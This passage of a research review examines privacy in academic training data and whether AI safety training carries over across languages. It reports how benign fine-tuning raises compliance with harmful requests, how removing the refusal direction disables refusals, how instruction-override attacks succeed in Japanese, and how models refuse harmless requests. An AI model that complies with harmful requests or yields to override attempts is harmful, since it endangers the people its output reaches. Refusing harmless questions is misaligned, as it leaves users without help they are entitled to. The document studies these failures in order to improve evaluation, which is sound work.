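| English mC4 | 74 | 1,505 | 5.1 |
| OSCAR | 132 | 225 | 14.6 |

The paper's own rates differ for C4, English mC4 and OSCAR. It gives 3 email addresses per million tokens for C4 and 423 for English mC4, which doesn't match its counts. The researchers seem to have divided each of the three collections' totals by the token count of another. By the printed rates, academic papers contain about three times as many email addresses per token as C4, but by the corrected rates they contain about a fifth as many.

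The advantage disappears again if one counts by document, because peS2o has about five email addresses per hundred papers and C4 has two per hundred pages. Five is still surprisingly low, since most papers print at least one author's address. This is probably partly because whoever extracted the text separated the authors' details from the body of the paper. If so, a developer who trains on complete papers would include many more addresses.

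The email estimate for peS2o is fairly reliable, because 97 of the 100 matches that the researchers checked were real. The phone number estimates for papers are less reliable, because the researchers had few matches to check. The peS2o sample contained only 13, of which four were real, and one of the false matches was a university ethics board's approval number. The only S2ORC match they checked was real, so they counted all 1.47 million matches as real. If S2ORC's matches were as unreliable as peS2o's, the true number would be about 450,000.

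The size of the peS2o sample is puzzling. The researchers drew it from 100,000 documents, which should have contained nearly 9,000 phone-like strings if these were spread evenly through the collection. The strings may be concentrated in a few papers, or the two searches may have worked differently.

A more serious problem is that patterns find only information with a standard format, a limit shared by tools for removing personal information. Elazar and colleagues point out that details which seem anonymous can identify someone when combined. Academic text contains many such details. A medical case report may give a patient's age, occupation, rare diagnosis and hospital. A study based on interviews may quote the only midwife in a small town. Neither needs to contain a name or email address. Most of the addresses the search finds in papers belong to authors who printed them so that readers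 could contact them. For papers, then, these counts mainly measure the least sensitive personal information and miss the most sensitive.

They also don't show how easily a model could memorise a detail. Memorisation is more likely when the same text appears many times. A third of the documents in S2ORC have exact duplicates, compared with less than half a percent in the cleaned peS2o. Both contain the same kind of papers, so how a developer processes the text can matter more for privacy than its academic origin.

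### Text that readers of a paper never see

arXiv is the largest repository of preprints, which are papers made public before formal review. Most authors have to upload their source files with the finished paper, and anyone can download them. Pennekamp, Lohmöller and colleagues (2026) examined the source files of 2.7 million submissions, all those available up to the end of 2025. In 88% of them, they found material that the finished paper does not need, such as unused files, comments in the text and data about how a file was made.

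That figure does not measure how often papers contain personal information, and much of the material is presumably harmless. But the material included survey data that identified people, reviewers' remarks, and passwords. The researchers counted a paper if any version of it contained such material, because arXiv keeps old versions public after an author uploads a corrected one.

Dubniczky, Borsos and colleagues (*You Have Been LaTeXpOsEd*, 2025) looked more closely at 100,000 submissions. They combined pattern matching with language models, because pattern matching can find an IP address but will miss a private quarrel between co-authors. They found thousands of cases of exposed personal information, along with confidential peer reviews. This suggests that fewer than one paper in ten is affected, which is much less alarming than 88% but still a large number across the whole of arXiv.

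They also estimate that, after a program removes repeated and purely technical comments, a commercial model could read the rest for about $344. A developer with the budget to pretrain a model can afford this check. Developers who extract text from the finished documents avoid the hidden comments. Those who use the source files have to remove them, and Pennekamp and colleagues found that existing cleaning tools do not do this reliably. They released a better tool, which deals with about 90% of the problems.

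Finished documents also need checking. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of openly documented models, describes one of the best documented academic collections, a set of PDFs that replaced peS2o. A crawler gathered them, starting mainly from academic sites and paper repositories. The developers then removed documents with personal information rather than relying on the collection's academic origin to protect privacy. They found that their software had to identify the type of each document, because a name and an employer are normal in many public documents, but a bank statement containing the same two facts does not belong in training data. Human annotators helped decide which types to exclude.

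### Datasets that researchers gathered

Research datasets may contain personal information about people who are neither academics nor willing participants. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports an audit of a widely used benchmark built from tobacco company records. The records contain Social Security numbers, birth dates and home addresses of employees, job applicants and people who wrote to the companies. The records became public through lawsuits that these people had no part in.

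The auditors removed thousands of Social Security numbers and now distribute the cleaned version of the benchmark by default. They cannot withdraw the original copies, which remain available elsewhere, and no one can now ask the people concerned for consent. An author who trained on the original benchmark could truthfully describe it as a standard academic dataset. This extreme case doesn't show how common the problem is, but it does show that a dataset can circulate among researchers for years before anyone removes information that could be used for identity theft.

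### University websites in German

The best recent evidence about offensive content comes from the websites of German universities, and it is some of the little evidence available outside English. In *RefinedGAW*, Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) processed 26 crawls, made between 2012 and 2025, of about 150 academic web domains and kept 122 million documents. A language model labelled each document for unsafe content and personal information, among other things. The same model had labelled several general German datasets, so the results are easier to compare than most.

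The model flagged safety concerns, ranging from mildly worrying text to sexual, harmful and illegal content, in 0.1% of the German academic web pages and 4% of those in general German web datasets. Idahl and colleagues had applied no safety filter, so they attribute the difference to the source. Measured by tokens, about 0.3% of the academic text is in documents with a concern, against 8.6% in the German part of FineWeb2, a large general web dataset. For PDFs the gap is smaller, at 0.1% against 0.5%. These results don't depend on a list of rude words, and they are good support for the claim that academic sources contain relatively little offensive content.

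The model flagged personal information in 11% of the academic web pages and 9% of the general ones, probably because universities publish staff directories and contact lists. Only 60% of the German web pages are labelled as academic research. Among PDFs, the model flagged personal information less often in academic documents than in general ones. The archive can preserve a student's name or phone number long after the university has removed it from the live page.

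These percentages depend on a model's labels, which nobody has compared with human judgements on this collection. If the model tends to overlook insults in academic prose, the 0.1% is too low. Idahl and colleagues warn that it may also miss personal information, and they tell users to check any automatic filter on German academic text before relying on it.

### Which languages the evidence covers

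Nearly all the other evidence here comes from English text. Elazar and colleagues and Longpre and colleagues analysed datasets that developers had assembled as English, and all the papers that Schulhoff and colleagues collected are in English. Academic writing also tends to be in English. Even on German universities' websites, English accounts for slightly more of the tokens (35%) than German (33%).

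When a developer says that a multilingual model's training data came mainly from academic sources, the statement therefore probably describes English text. The model's Telugu or Hausa training text is more likely to have come from the general web, and a low rate of insults in English physics papers is not evidence about that text. For LangBridge, the nearest evidence in the tables above is the figure for English mC4, which comes from a later version of the web crawl used to train mT5. English mC4 has about 290 times as many phone numbers per token as peS2o. The tables do not cover the other 100 languages.

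Running the same tools on those languages would not help much. An English word list finds hardly any insults in Telugu, and a classifier built from English comments was not trained to recognise them. The phone pattern matches the North American grouping of digits. A collection full of Telugu abuse and Indian phone numbers could therefore score well on all these tests.

Building detectors for another language takes new data and often new definitions. *Detecting Sensitive Personal Information in Japanese Pre-Training Corpora for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier for a category in Japanese privacy law that includes medical history and criminal records, which a search for email addresses would miss. So far, language models have supplied the labels, and the researchers plan to add human annotation. They have not decided whether to release the classifier, because someone could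 use it to find sensitive information instead of removing it. If builders keep such tools private, other developers will have to build their own, which few could afford for a language with a small market.

### A measurement that would settle the question

None of these studies directly tests a developer's statement about academic data. To test it, fluent readers would have to check random samples of the data used to train the model, separately for each language. They should read passages of equal length, say 500 tokens, so that long papers do not look worse than short web pages. They would record whether an offensive passage abuses someone or only quotes abuse, and whether a person who knows the field or the town could identify anyone described. They would also need to check general web text in the same language in the same way, because "relatively few" is a comparison.

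One person could read 3,000 random passages in one language in about 50 hours, at a minute per passage. If readers find no problem in n random passages, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n, so a clean sample of 3,000 would put the rate below 0.1%. Running an automatic detector on the same sample would show how many problems it misses, which Elazar and colleagues could not estimate for their patterns. Developers could then use the detector on the rest of the data with a known error rate.

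Even a low rate can leave many harmful passages. The 44 billion tokens of peS2o would make about 88 million passages of 500 tokens, and 0.1% of those is 88,000. Whether that is acceptable depends on what they contain. Few people would worry about quoted swear words, but identifying 88,000 patients would be a serious breach of privacy. For a LangBridge model, the people checking passages would also have to sample the web crawl used to train mT5, including its Telugu pages.

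## Whether harmless data and English safety training protect speakers of other languages

Even if fluent readers checked the training data in every language and found almost nothing offensive, the finished model could still help someone write threats in Hausa. Its safety training protects Hausa speakers only if the refusals it learned, mostly in English, carry over to Hausa and persist after further training on harmless text.

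### Harmless examples that weaken refusals

Developers often adapt a finished model by fine-tuning it on examples of the work they want it to do. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects refusals when the examples are harmless. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, write 1,000 general instructions with answers, and checked by hand that none contained toxic language or dealt with harmful subjects. The same model translated the examples into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog.

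The researchers fine-tuned six small models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, two from each of the open families Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3. In the main experiment, they trained each model for one pass through the examples, in a single language, and repeated every run with three random seeds.

They then gave the models 440 harmful requests on 44 topics, both in English and in the language used for fine-tuning. Native speakers had corrected the translated requests. A program translated the answers back into English, and another model judged whether each answer complied. The table shows, for three of the nine languages, the percentage of harmful requests that the smallest model in each family complied with.

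| Model | Fine-tuning language | English requests, before | English requests, after | Requests in that language, before | Requests in that language, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | English | 30.2 | 65.5 | – | – |
| Gemma 3 1B | Portuguese | 30.2 | 72.0 | 17.7 | 60.3 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Hindi | 30.2 | 76.8 | 16.6 | 42.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | English | 34.5 | 38.4 | – | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Portuguese | 34.5 | 49.5 | 13.2 | 25.8 |
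| Llama 3.2 1B | Hindi | 34.5 | 50.5 | 23.0 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | English | 83.2 | 69.8 | – | – |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2 | 72.5 | 65.7 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Hindi | 83.2 | 36.5 | 42.3 | 4.8 |

Fine-tuning on a thousand harmless Hindi examples more than doubled Gemma's compliance with harmful requests in both Hindi and English. Llama became safer in Hindi but less safe in English, so a developer who tested it only in Hindi would have wrongly concluded that it had become safer overall. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma generally became safer in English after fine-tuning in other languages, but Portuguese fine-tuning quadrupled its compliance with harmful requests in Portuguese, which an English-only test would have missed.

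The main experiment changed the models fairly strongly, but a gentler setting still clearly raised the smallest Gemma's compliance in English, to 37% after Portuguese fine-tuning and 45% after Hindi. In a smaller test on models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, Llama again became more compliant in English and the Qwen models less so.

Ordinary tests of ability did not reliably reveal the damage. Hawkins and colleagues compared the change in compliance with the change in each model's score on a short general knowledge test. In the smallest Gemma, the two tended to rise together. In the smallest Llama, compliance rose while the score fell. In three other models, compliance generally fell while the score rose or stayed about the same.

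Lower compliance does not always mean that a model has become safer. After fine-tuning, the smallest Qwen also complied with fewer harmless requests, which suggests that it was breaking down. After five passes through the examples, compliance with harmful requests often fell to zero, probably because the models had stopped working properly.

The experiment used general instructions, so it cannot show whether maths problems or research papers would have the same effect. But it shows that a developer can inspect every example, find nothing wrong and still end up with a less safe model. LangBridge avoids this kind of damage to its English-centred model by leaving the weights unchanged, but the model then receives input unlike anything in its safety training.

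### Language specialists and merged models

Teaching a model to work well in another language usually takes far more than a thousand examples. In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, Shin and Hwang (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 70,000 to 80,000 general instructions in Korean, Bengali, Swahili or Telugu. They also trained a safety specialist from each model on 2,000 English safety examples.

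They tested the results with MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests available in ten languages, and translated the requests into Telugu themselves. Two other models judged the same answers. The table gives the average percentage of unsafe answers across the four languages.

| Version | Llama, judged by Gemma 3 | Llama, judged by Qwen3Guard | Qwen, judged by Gemma 3 | Qwen, judged by Qwen3Guard |
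|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.0 | 32.6 | 41.4 | 22.2 |
| Language training only | 53.9 | 37.8 | 51.9 | 32.3 |
| English safety training only | 24.2 | 16.0 | 41.3 | 21.6 |
| Language and safety examples mixed | 38.7 | 26.0 | 42.7 | 25.8 |
| Language and safety specialists merged | 31.4 | 18.7 | 38.1 | 21.5 |

Language training raised the average share of unsafe answers from both models, but most of the increase came from Korean. By Gemma's ratings, the share of Qwen's Korean answers that were unsafe rose from 10.7% to 44.6%. The Swahili share was already high, so it had less room to rise, and it stayed near 73%.

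The last row of the table shows an attempt to recover safety without further training. Shin and Hwang subtracted the original model's weights from each specialist's to measure how much safety training and language training had changed each layer. They then built a merged model, taking each layer from the specialist whose training had clearly changed it more. If neither change was clearly larger, they averaged the two specialists' layers. The merged models kept about the same general ability as the language specialists and gave fewer unsafe answers than the original models.

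The gain was large in Llama and small in Qwen. This makes sense because English safety training had barely helped Qwen in the four languages, so merging had little improvement to transfer.

Developers also merge models to keep the safety they already have. In *BYOL*, Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026) describe how they added Chichewa, a language of Malawi, and Māori to an existing multilingual model. They had a large model rewrite the training text and remove toxic and harmful material, trained a specialist for each language, and combined the weights:

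M = G₀ + α(G₁ − G₀) + β(E − G₀)

G₀ is the general model after pretraining, G₁ is the same model after it has learned to follow instructions, and E is the language specialist. The numbers α and β set how much of each change to add. Zamir and colleagues say that this preserves the general model's safety behaviour, and they cite earlier work on merging.

The formula restores the changes that taught the general model to refuse, but the language training alters the same weights and could partly undo them. When Shin and Hwang added up the changes in a similar way, the merged Qwen was slightly less safe than the original according to both judges, even though one of the merged models was a safety specialist. The Chichewa and Māori models did about 12% better than strong multilingual models on a range of benchmarks, but given the results of Hawkins and colleagues, this gain in ability is weak evidence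 that the models still refuse harmful requests. Finding out would require testing their refusals in Chichewa and Māori.

### How much carries over from English

Researchers have worried for a few years that safety training might not carry over to other languages. XSafety, a 2023 benchmark, covers 14 kinds of harm in ten languages with about 28,000 prompts, many of them machine-translated. According to *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), tests such as XSafety and MultiJail established that models' safeguards often weaken outside English.

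Open models released in 2024 also gave harmful answers more often in some other languages than in English. Miao, Qiu and colleagues found in *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) that Gemma 2 9B gave harmful answers to 2.5% of MultiJail requests in English and 20.3% in Bengali. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 14.6% in English, 49.5% in Bengali and 52.4% in Korean, a language with plenty of digital text.

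These gaps show that protection was incomplete, but some of it may still have come from English. Shin and Hwang tested this more directly by training their safety specialists on the same English examples and then measuring safety in other languages. In English, unsafe answers almost disappeared from both Llama and Qwen. Across the other four languages, they fell by about half in Llama and hardly at all in Qwen. How much English safety training carries over therefore depends heavily on the model.

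Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) ran a larger experiment with 12 European languages in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. They retrained two Llama models from which other developers had deliberately removed the ability to refuse. The training data consisted of pairs of answers to harmful requests, in which the preferred answer was always a refusal. The next table gives the percentage of harmful requests that received a harmful answer. The widely covered languages are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The less covered ones are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

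| Safety training | 8B model, widely covered | 8B model, less covered | 70B model, widely covered | 70B model, less covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's own, before removal | 2.0 | 18.5 | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| Refusals removed | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English only | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Six widely covered languages | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| All except English | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| All 12 languages | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

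Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English training alone is not enough. After English-only training, the larger model still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of requests in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak, which supports their conclusion. But English training removed most of the harmful answers in every language. In the smaller model, it worked better for the less covered languages than training in all 12 languages, which used 12 times as many examples.

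These results probably make transfer look easier than it is. The test requests came from the same automatic process as the training requests and covered the same kinds of harm. The starting models had also received safety training before someone removed their refusals, so the English examples may have restored safety behavior they had already learned. All 12 languages are European and use the Latin alphabet.

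The researchers also trained the smaller model in one language at a time, and found that safety carried over better between related languages. After Portuguese training, the model gave harmful answers to 2.1% of requests in Spanish and 26.1% in Latvian. After Polish training, however, it gave harmful answers slightly less often in Spanish (4.7%) than in Czech (5.6%), which is much closer to Polish. For requests in Polish, English training worked better than Czech training. Training in a related language may help, but these figures don't show that it is a better choice than English.

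### Looking for refusals inside a model

Some researchers have tried to find out why safety carries over by examining a model's internal activity. As a model reads a request, each layer produces a long list of numbers. Researchers collect these lists for many harmful and harmless English requests, average each group, and subtract one average from the other:

r(English) = average(harmful English requests) − average(harmless English requests)

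The result is often called the refusal direction because removing it can stop a model from refusing. Krasnodębska and colleagues started with models in which developers had already disabled refusal this way.

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) calculated the same difference for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They took harmful English questions, corrected machine translations of them, and had native speakers write a second version with local references. They then measured how much of the English direction reappeared in each language:

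retained share = 100 × [r(English) · r(other language)] ÷ [r(English) · r(English)]

A value of 100% means that harmful and harmless requests in the other language differ along the English direction as strongly as they do in English. A value of 0% means they do not differ along it, and a negative value means they differ in the opposite way. The table shows results for direct translations at a middle layer of three models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

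| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 2.1% | −0.6% | −7.4% | 3.7% |
| Llama | −7.4% | −1.6% | 27.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | −1.2% | 1.0% | −1.1% | 8.6% |

Only Swahili in Llama retained more than 10%. The locally adapted requests gave similar results. Oppong and colleagues infer that the models often understand a harmful request without connecting it to the safety behaviour they learned in English. In one example, Mistral complied with a harmful request in fluent Swahili, so it had clearly understood it.

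This measure cannot show what a model will do. The direction separates harmful from harmless requests, so it also reflects differences in topic and wording. A model might refuse in Hausa through some other internal process, and its retained share would then be near zero even though it refuses. Oppong and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. They also note that models split Amharic words into many small fragments, which could distort the measurement regardless of how safe the model is.

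They therefore estimated how likely the models were to begin a standard refusal, such as "I'm sorry" or its equivalent in the other language. The average was about 1%. The probability was highest in Hausa, at 3.6%, even though almost none of the English direction had survived there, and was only 0.2% in Swahili. So the internal measure did not predict which language would have more refusals.

Counting standard phrases must also miss many safe answers. When Miao and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B in Swahili, it gave harmful answers to 38% of requests in one test and 49% in another, so at least half its answers were safe in each test. The two teams used different requests, but that could hardly explain such a large difference.

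Hawkins and colleagues give another reason for caution. They measured how far fine-tuning moved a similar internal direction. English examples moved it furthest in five of six models, yet the versions fine-tuned on English often stayed closest to their original rate of compliance. Small movements coincided with more compliance in the Llama models, but with more refusals in the larger Gemma and Qwen models.

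Miao and colleagues obtained stronger evidence by interfering with the models. They looked for neurons, the small units within each layer, that mattered for refusing harmful requests but not for answering ordinary ones. They linked two neurons in neighbouring layers if they tended to be active together or if changing one affected the other. Some of these chains, which they call safety pathways, appeared in both English and another language.

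The researchers then set the shared neurons to their average activity during ordinary requests. On one test, the rate of harmful answers to harmful requests in languages other than English rose from 33% to 92% in Qwen3 8B and from 31% to 53% in Llama. Changing the same number of randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. Before any changes, the models also tended to be safer in languages that shared more neurons with English.

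Surprisingly, disabling all of a language's safety pathways in Qwen raised the rate to only 83%, less than disabling just the ones shared with English. Perhaps the larger intervention also damaged the model's ability to give useful answers to harmful requests. Even so, the experiment shows that some refusals in other languages depend on neurons that also support refusals in English.

Studies of models' internal activity still conflict. Oppong and colleagues reject a universal refusal direction for the four languages they studied, but they cite a 2025 paper whose title states that the direction is universal across "safety-aligned languages". The choice of languages may explain part of the disagreement, since Oppong and colleagues say that no models of this size have had explicit safety training in African languages. If a small overlap with English matters a great deal, the low retained shares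 and the large effects that Miao and colleagues found could also both be right.

### What human readers found in ten languages

The most careful reading of models' answers comes from *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, the report on the joint government exercise. Singapore's AI Safety Institute led the work, with partners from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu.

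The partners translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to make a model ignore its instructions. People then judged whether each answer from two models was safe and relevant. On average, they accepted 85.1% of the answers from one model and 73.7% from the other. The report does not identify which model received which score.

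In every language, both models stayed within roughly 10 to 15% of their English results. The gap was much wider for attempts to override instructions, where at least one model gave acceptable answers only about 50% of the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. The Japanese team found that such attempts succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. Japanese and Korean have plenty of digital text, so a model's safeguards can be weak even in a widely used language.

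The models did not always answer best in English. On privacy, English answers were about 8% less acceptable than those in the best other language for one model, and about 14% less for the other. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in some categories, so the choice of model can matter more than the average gap between languages.

The report calls its results indicative. Most figures come from a single run, few people checked each language, and reviewers sometimes changed their minds on rereading an answer. Speakers of different languages also had unequal control over the test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that Kenya's team annotated the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis, but worked from results produced on Singapore's platform. There is no record that the team had direct access to the models. Harms that matter in Kenya but did not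 fit the agreed categories could therefore have gone untested.

### Models that are less safe in English

Gaps between languages can look quite different in commercial models. Zhang and colleagues tested 16 models from five families on the MultiJail requests, most of them at several randomness settings. GPT-5.2 judged the resulting 1.9 million answers, which covered 61 configurations and ten languages.

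| Model family | Unsafe answers across all ten languages | Configurations that were least safe in English |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.3–4.4% | 2 of 5 |
| DeepSeek | 2.9–3.0% | All 4 |
| GPT | 4.2–6.6% | None |
| Gemini | 3.5–11.8% | None |
| Grok | 5.3–28.1% | All 16 |

Most of these rates are far lower than those of the small open models. GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier research would predict. Grok was least safe in English, where 22.0% of its answers were unsafe, compared with 12.3% in Bengali. To test whether Grok had failed to understand the Bengali requests, the researchers checked its safe answers in less covered languages. Only 2.2% showed that it had misunderstood, too few to explain the difference.

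Of the 61 configurations, 22 were least safe in English, but 16 of these were versions of Grok, so the pattern is less general than it first appears. In a repeat of the test with XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations were least safe in English, of which eight were versions of Grok and eight of GPT. The language in which a model is least safe can therefore depend on the test.

Many of the models tested were small, cheap versions even at the time, and the companies have since released stronger ones. MultiJail has been public for years, so developers may have trained their models on it or on similar requests. A low average across ten languages, none of them Hausa or Amharic, does not guarantee that a model is safe in languages outside the test.

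### Separating the causes of a gap

An unsafe answer in Swahili may come from weak safety training, but also from a difficult request, a poor translation or a mistaken judge. Zhang and colleagues separated some of these causes with a method from educational testing, where examiners want to distinguish an able student from an easy exam. For request i, model j and language L, they estimate

P(safe) = σ(aᵢ × [(θⱼ + δⱼʟ) − (βᵢ + γʟ + τᵢʟ)])

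The function σ turns any number into a probability. The model's general safety is θ, and δ is its particular strength or weakness in the language. The difficulty of handling the request safely in English is β, γ is the extra difficulty of the language as a whole, and τ is any remaining difficulty of that request in that language. The number a measures how well the request distinguishes safer models from less safe ones.

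In Javanese, 44% of the requests were harder to handle safely than in English, even after the researchers allowed for the language's general effect. The share was 34% in Swahili and ranged from 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. The hardest requests more often concerned theft or weapons than abstract subjects such as discrimination. Models also answered less consistently in languages with less coverage, so a single run can miss an unsafe answer.

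Poor translation explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but it caused some of the most extreme cases. One translator had turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car", which made the request harmless. Native speakers rated 945 translated requests in Chinese, Thai and Bengali and found noticeable problems in 11%. Even accurate translations can lose their meaning when they mention an American institution or a slur that local readers do not know. The native speakers examined 30 well-translated requests with the most extreme results and found such a mismatch in 12 of them.

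Comprehension was a bigger problem in the smaller open models. In the joint exercise, models sometimes answered Kiswahili prompts by repeating them or by answering a different question. Oppong and colleagues saw models copy prompts in Twi and produce corrupted text in Amharic. Incoherent answers contain no usable instructions for a crime, but they also fail to help frightened people who ask for it.

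Errors by automatic judges can be larger than the gaps researchers hope to measure. Three judges have assessed Llama 3.1 8B on MultiJail in the same languages, and the table shows the percentage of answers each one labeled unsafe.

| Language | Gemma 3 | Qwen3Guard | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 37.8 | 36.1 | 52.4 |
| Bengali | 42.8 | 36.6 | 49.5 |
| Swahili | 55.9 | 14.7 | 37.8 |

Shin and Hwang used Gemma and Qwen3Guard to rate the same answers, while Miao and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate a separate set, so small differences between the last column and the others mean little. But Gemma rated the Swahili answers the least safe of the three languages, and Qwen3Guard rated them the safest. At least one of the two must be badly wrong, and nobody can tell which without fluent human readers.

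In the joint exercise, people disagreed with the automatic judge on 18.9% of the Japanese labels, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. Most often, the judge had accepted an answer because it began with a warning and had missed the harmful content that followed. In one set of 400 Japanese answers from each model, human readers found 81 unacceptable answers from the first model and 30 from the second. The judge flagged only 41 and 11 of these, and no others. Relying on it would have understated the number of unacceptable answers by about half for the first model and nearly two-thirds for the second.

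In Kiswahili, the judge also sometimes failed to recognise an answer that began "Samahani, siwezi..." ("Sorry, I can't...") as a refusal, and marked some harmless answers as unacceptable. Judges do better in some settings. In Zhang and colleagues' study, human readers agreed with GPT-5.2 at least 93% of the time on whether an answer was safe, though for seven of the ten languages they either read English or relied on Google Translate.

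*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the report on a later joint exercise, describes using two judge models alongside human readers. A person can recheck cases where the judges disagree, as they did on Swahili, but this can miss mistakes that both judges make. In *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends checking a judge separately for each language before relying on it.

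In a hosted service, the company's screening may also contribute to weaker safety outside English. The Frontier Model Forum says it is still unclear whether the cause is the model, the classifier that screens its requests and answers, or both. This matters to the Hausa health charity because it would lose the classifier if it switched to a downloaded model.

### When a model refuses too much

All these tests reward refusals, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. It would also be useless to a Hausa speaker who wanted to know which medicines are safe during pregnancy. People with few other sources of advice in their language lose the most when a model refuses a reasonable question.

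Some of the tests even reward refusals of harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues had a model rate the 315 MultiJail requests and found that 45 were harmless or mostly harmless. One was a request for ways to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details. A model that refuses this request counts as safe, although it has failed to help someone prevent a crime.

Safety training can make a model refuse harmless questions. Krasnodębska and colleagues trained their models only on harmful requests, with a refusal always marked as the better answer. Scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test barely changed, so the models had kept most of their knowledge. But such a test doesn't measure whether a model would refuse an innocent question about poisons or explosives.

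A refusal can also be hard for the user to understand. After English-only safety training, the smaller Llama answered German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian requests in the same language far less often. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the safest of the other open models tested, almost always refused with the same English sentence, whatever the request's language. Someone who reads no English would not learn from it what was wrong with the question or where to find help.

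In the joint exercise, an answer was rated higher if it explained the refusal or suggested a legal alternative. Models generally did so in all ten languages, but the Farsi reviewers found the supporting information better in English. Refusals were less direct in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, which the report links to politeness. A judge that looks only for a blunt "I can't" could mistake a polite refusal for compliance, and a developer who trusted that judge might train the model to refuse even more.

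Detecting excessive refusal in Hausa would require a fluent speaker to pair each harmful request with a harmless one on the same subject. For example, a request for help poisoning someone could go with a question about the safe dose of a malaria drug. Testers could then use the selectivity score that Lee and colleagues applied to English biology questions.

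## What lies behind claims that a model is safe in many languages

Few developers write their own test questions in languages such as Hausa, so those who say that a model is safe in many languages usually rely on a few published datasets, each covering a dozen or more. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (August 2026), three auditors from the group Black in AI Safety & Ethics examine such datasets and separately judge each language slice, the part of a dataset that is in one language.

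The audit covers Hausa, Swahili and French, chosen to represent languages with few, moderate and many resources. Of the 21 resources found, 20 count as datasets, because the other only retranslates and reruns an existing set of questions. Some datasets cover two of the languages, and counting each dataset once per language gives 25 slices: seven in Hausa, ten in Swahili and eight in French.

### How the auditors checked a slice

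For each slice, the auditors filled in 31 fields. These record who wrote the text and in which language, how many items there are, which harms they cover, whether a native speaker reviewed them, how much the labellers agreed, and whether anyone can download the data and under what licence. They compared the original paper with the dataset's online description and, where they could, with the data files.

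The checking exposed some of their own mistakes. They had listed one dataset under Hausa because a second-hand description suggested that it covered the language, but it does not. Descriptions of two others implied that native speakers had written the text, but according to the papers' methods sections, the creators wrote it in English and machine-translated it.

The auditors sort the problems into six kinds, which they call gaps.

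| Kind of gap | What counts as a gap | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Text is translated or synthetic | Severe | Moderate | Mild |
| Agreement | Labellers disagreed, or nobody reported whether they agreed | Mixed | Severe | Moderate |
| Access | Data are unreleased, restricted or unlicensed | Severe | Moderate | Mild |
| Harm coverage | Some harms have no native-language data | Severe | Moderate | Mild |
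| Reuse | Several datasets contain the same text | Mild | Severe | Mild |
| Measured quality | One study scores the language below another | Below threshold | Above threshold | No comparison |

Agreement and reuse don't get steadily worse from French to Hausa, as every row would if the problem were simply a shortage of data. On harm coverage, Swahili and French have native data for the same number of harms, despite their different ratings.

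### Seven Hausa datasets on paper

A developer could truthfully count seven safety resources in Hausa, but could use far fewer. NaijaOffens is advertised as having 17,150 labelled tweets, but they were never released. The auditors say they dropped this dataset, yet they still count it among their seven Hausa resources and their 20 datasets. HOC is available only on request, with no stated size or licence. AfriSenti has 22,155 Hausa tweets, but its labels record whether a tweet is positive or negative, not whether it is harmful. Its creators also deleted offensive content while collecting the tweets.

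Two more resources are small or partly missing. LSR has 14 Hausa test questions, all written by one author, and no native speaker reviewed them. The TukaBench paper describes 986 Hausa items, but the released files contain 300. AfriHate is more substantial, with 6,644 tweets labelled for hate and abuse. The seventh resource, UbuntuGuard, consists of machine-translated synthetic conversations and safety policies.

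The auditors worry most that these weaknesses affect the same parts of the data. Each paper may describe its dataset accurately, but someone who checks only the size, or only the licence, will see one small problem at a time.

### The same pipeline in two languages

UbuntuGuard allows the most direct comparison between Hausa and Swahili. Experts wrote questions in English, language models turned them into policies and conversations, and a program translated the results into African languages. In each language, one native speaker checked 20 sampled pairs. The translations were also scored automatically, with 70 as the lowest acceptable score.

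| Material | Hausa | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 66.37 | 93.30 |
| Conversations | 93.31 | 96.99 |

The Hausa conversations passed easily, so the program could evidently translate everyday Hausa. It failed on the policies, which are more formal and structured. The released resource still includes the Hausa policies and presents ten African languages as comparably covered.

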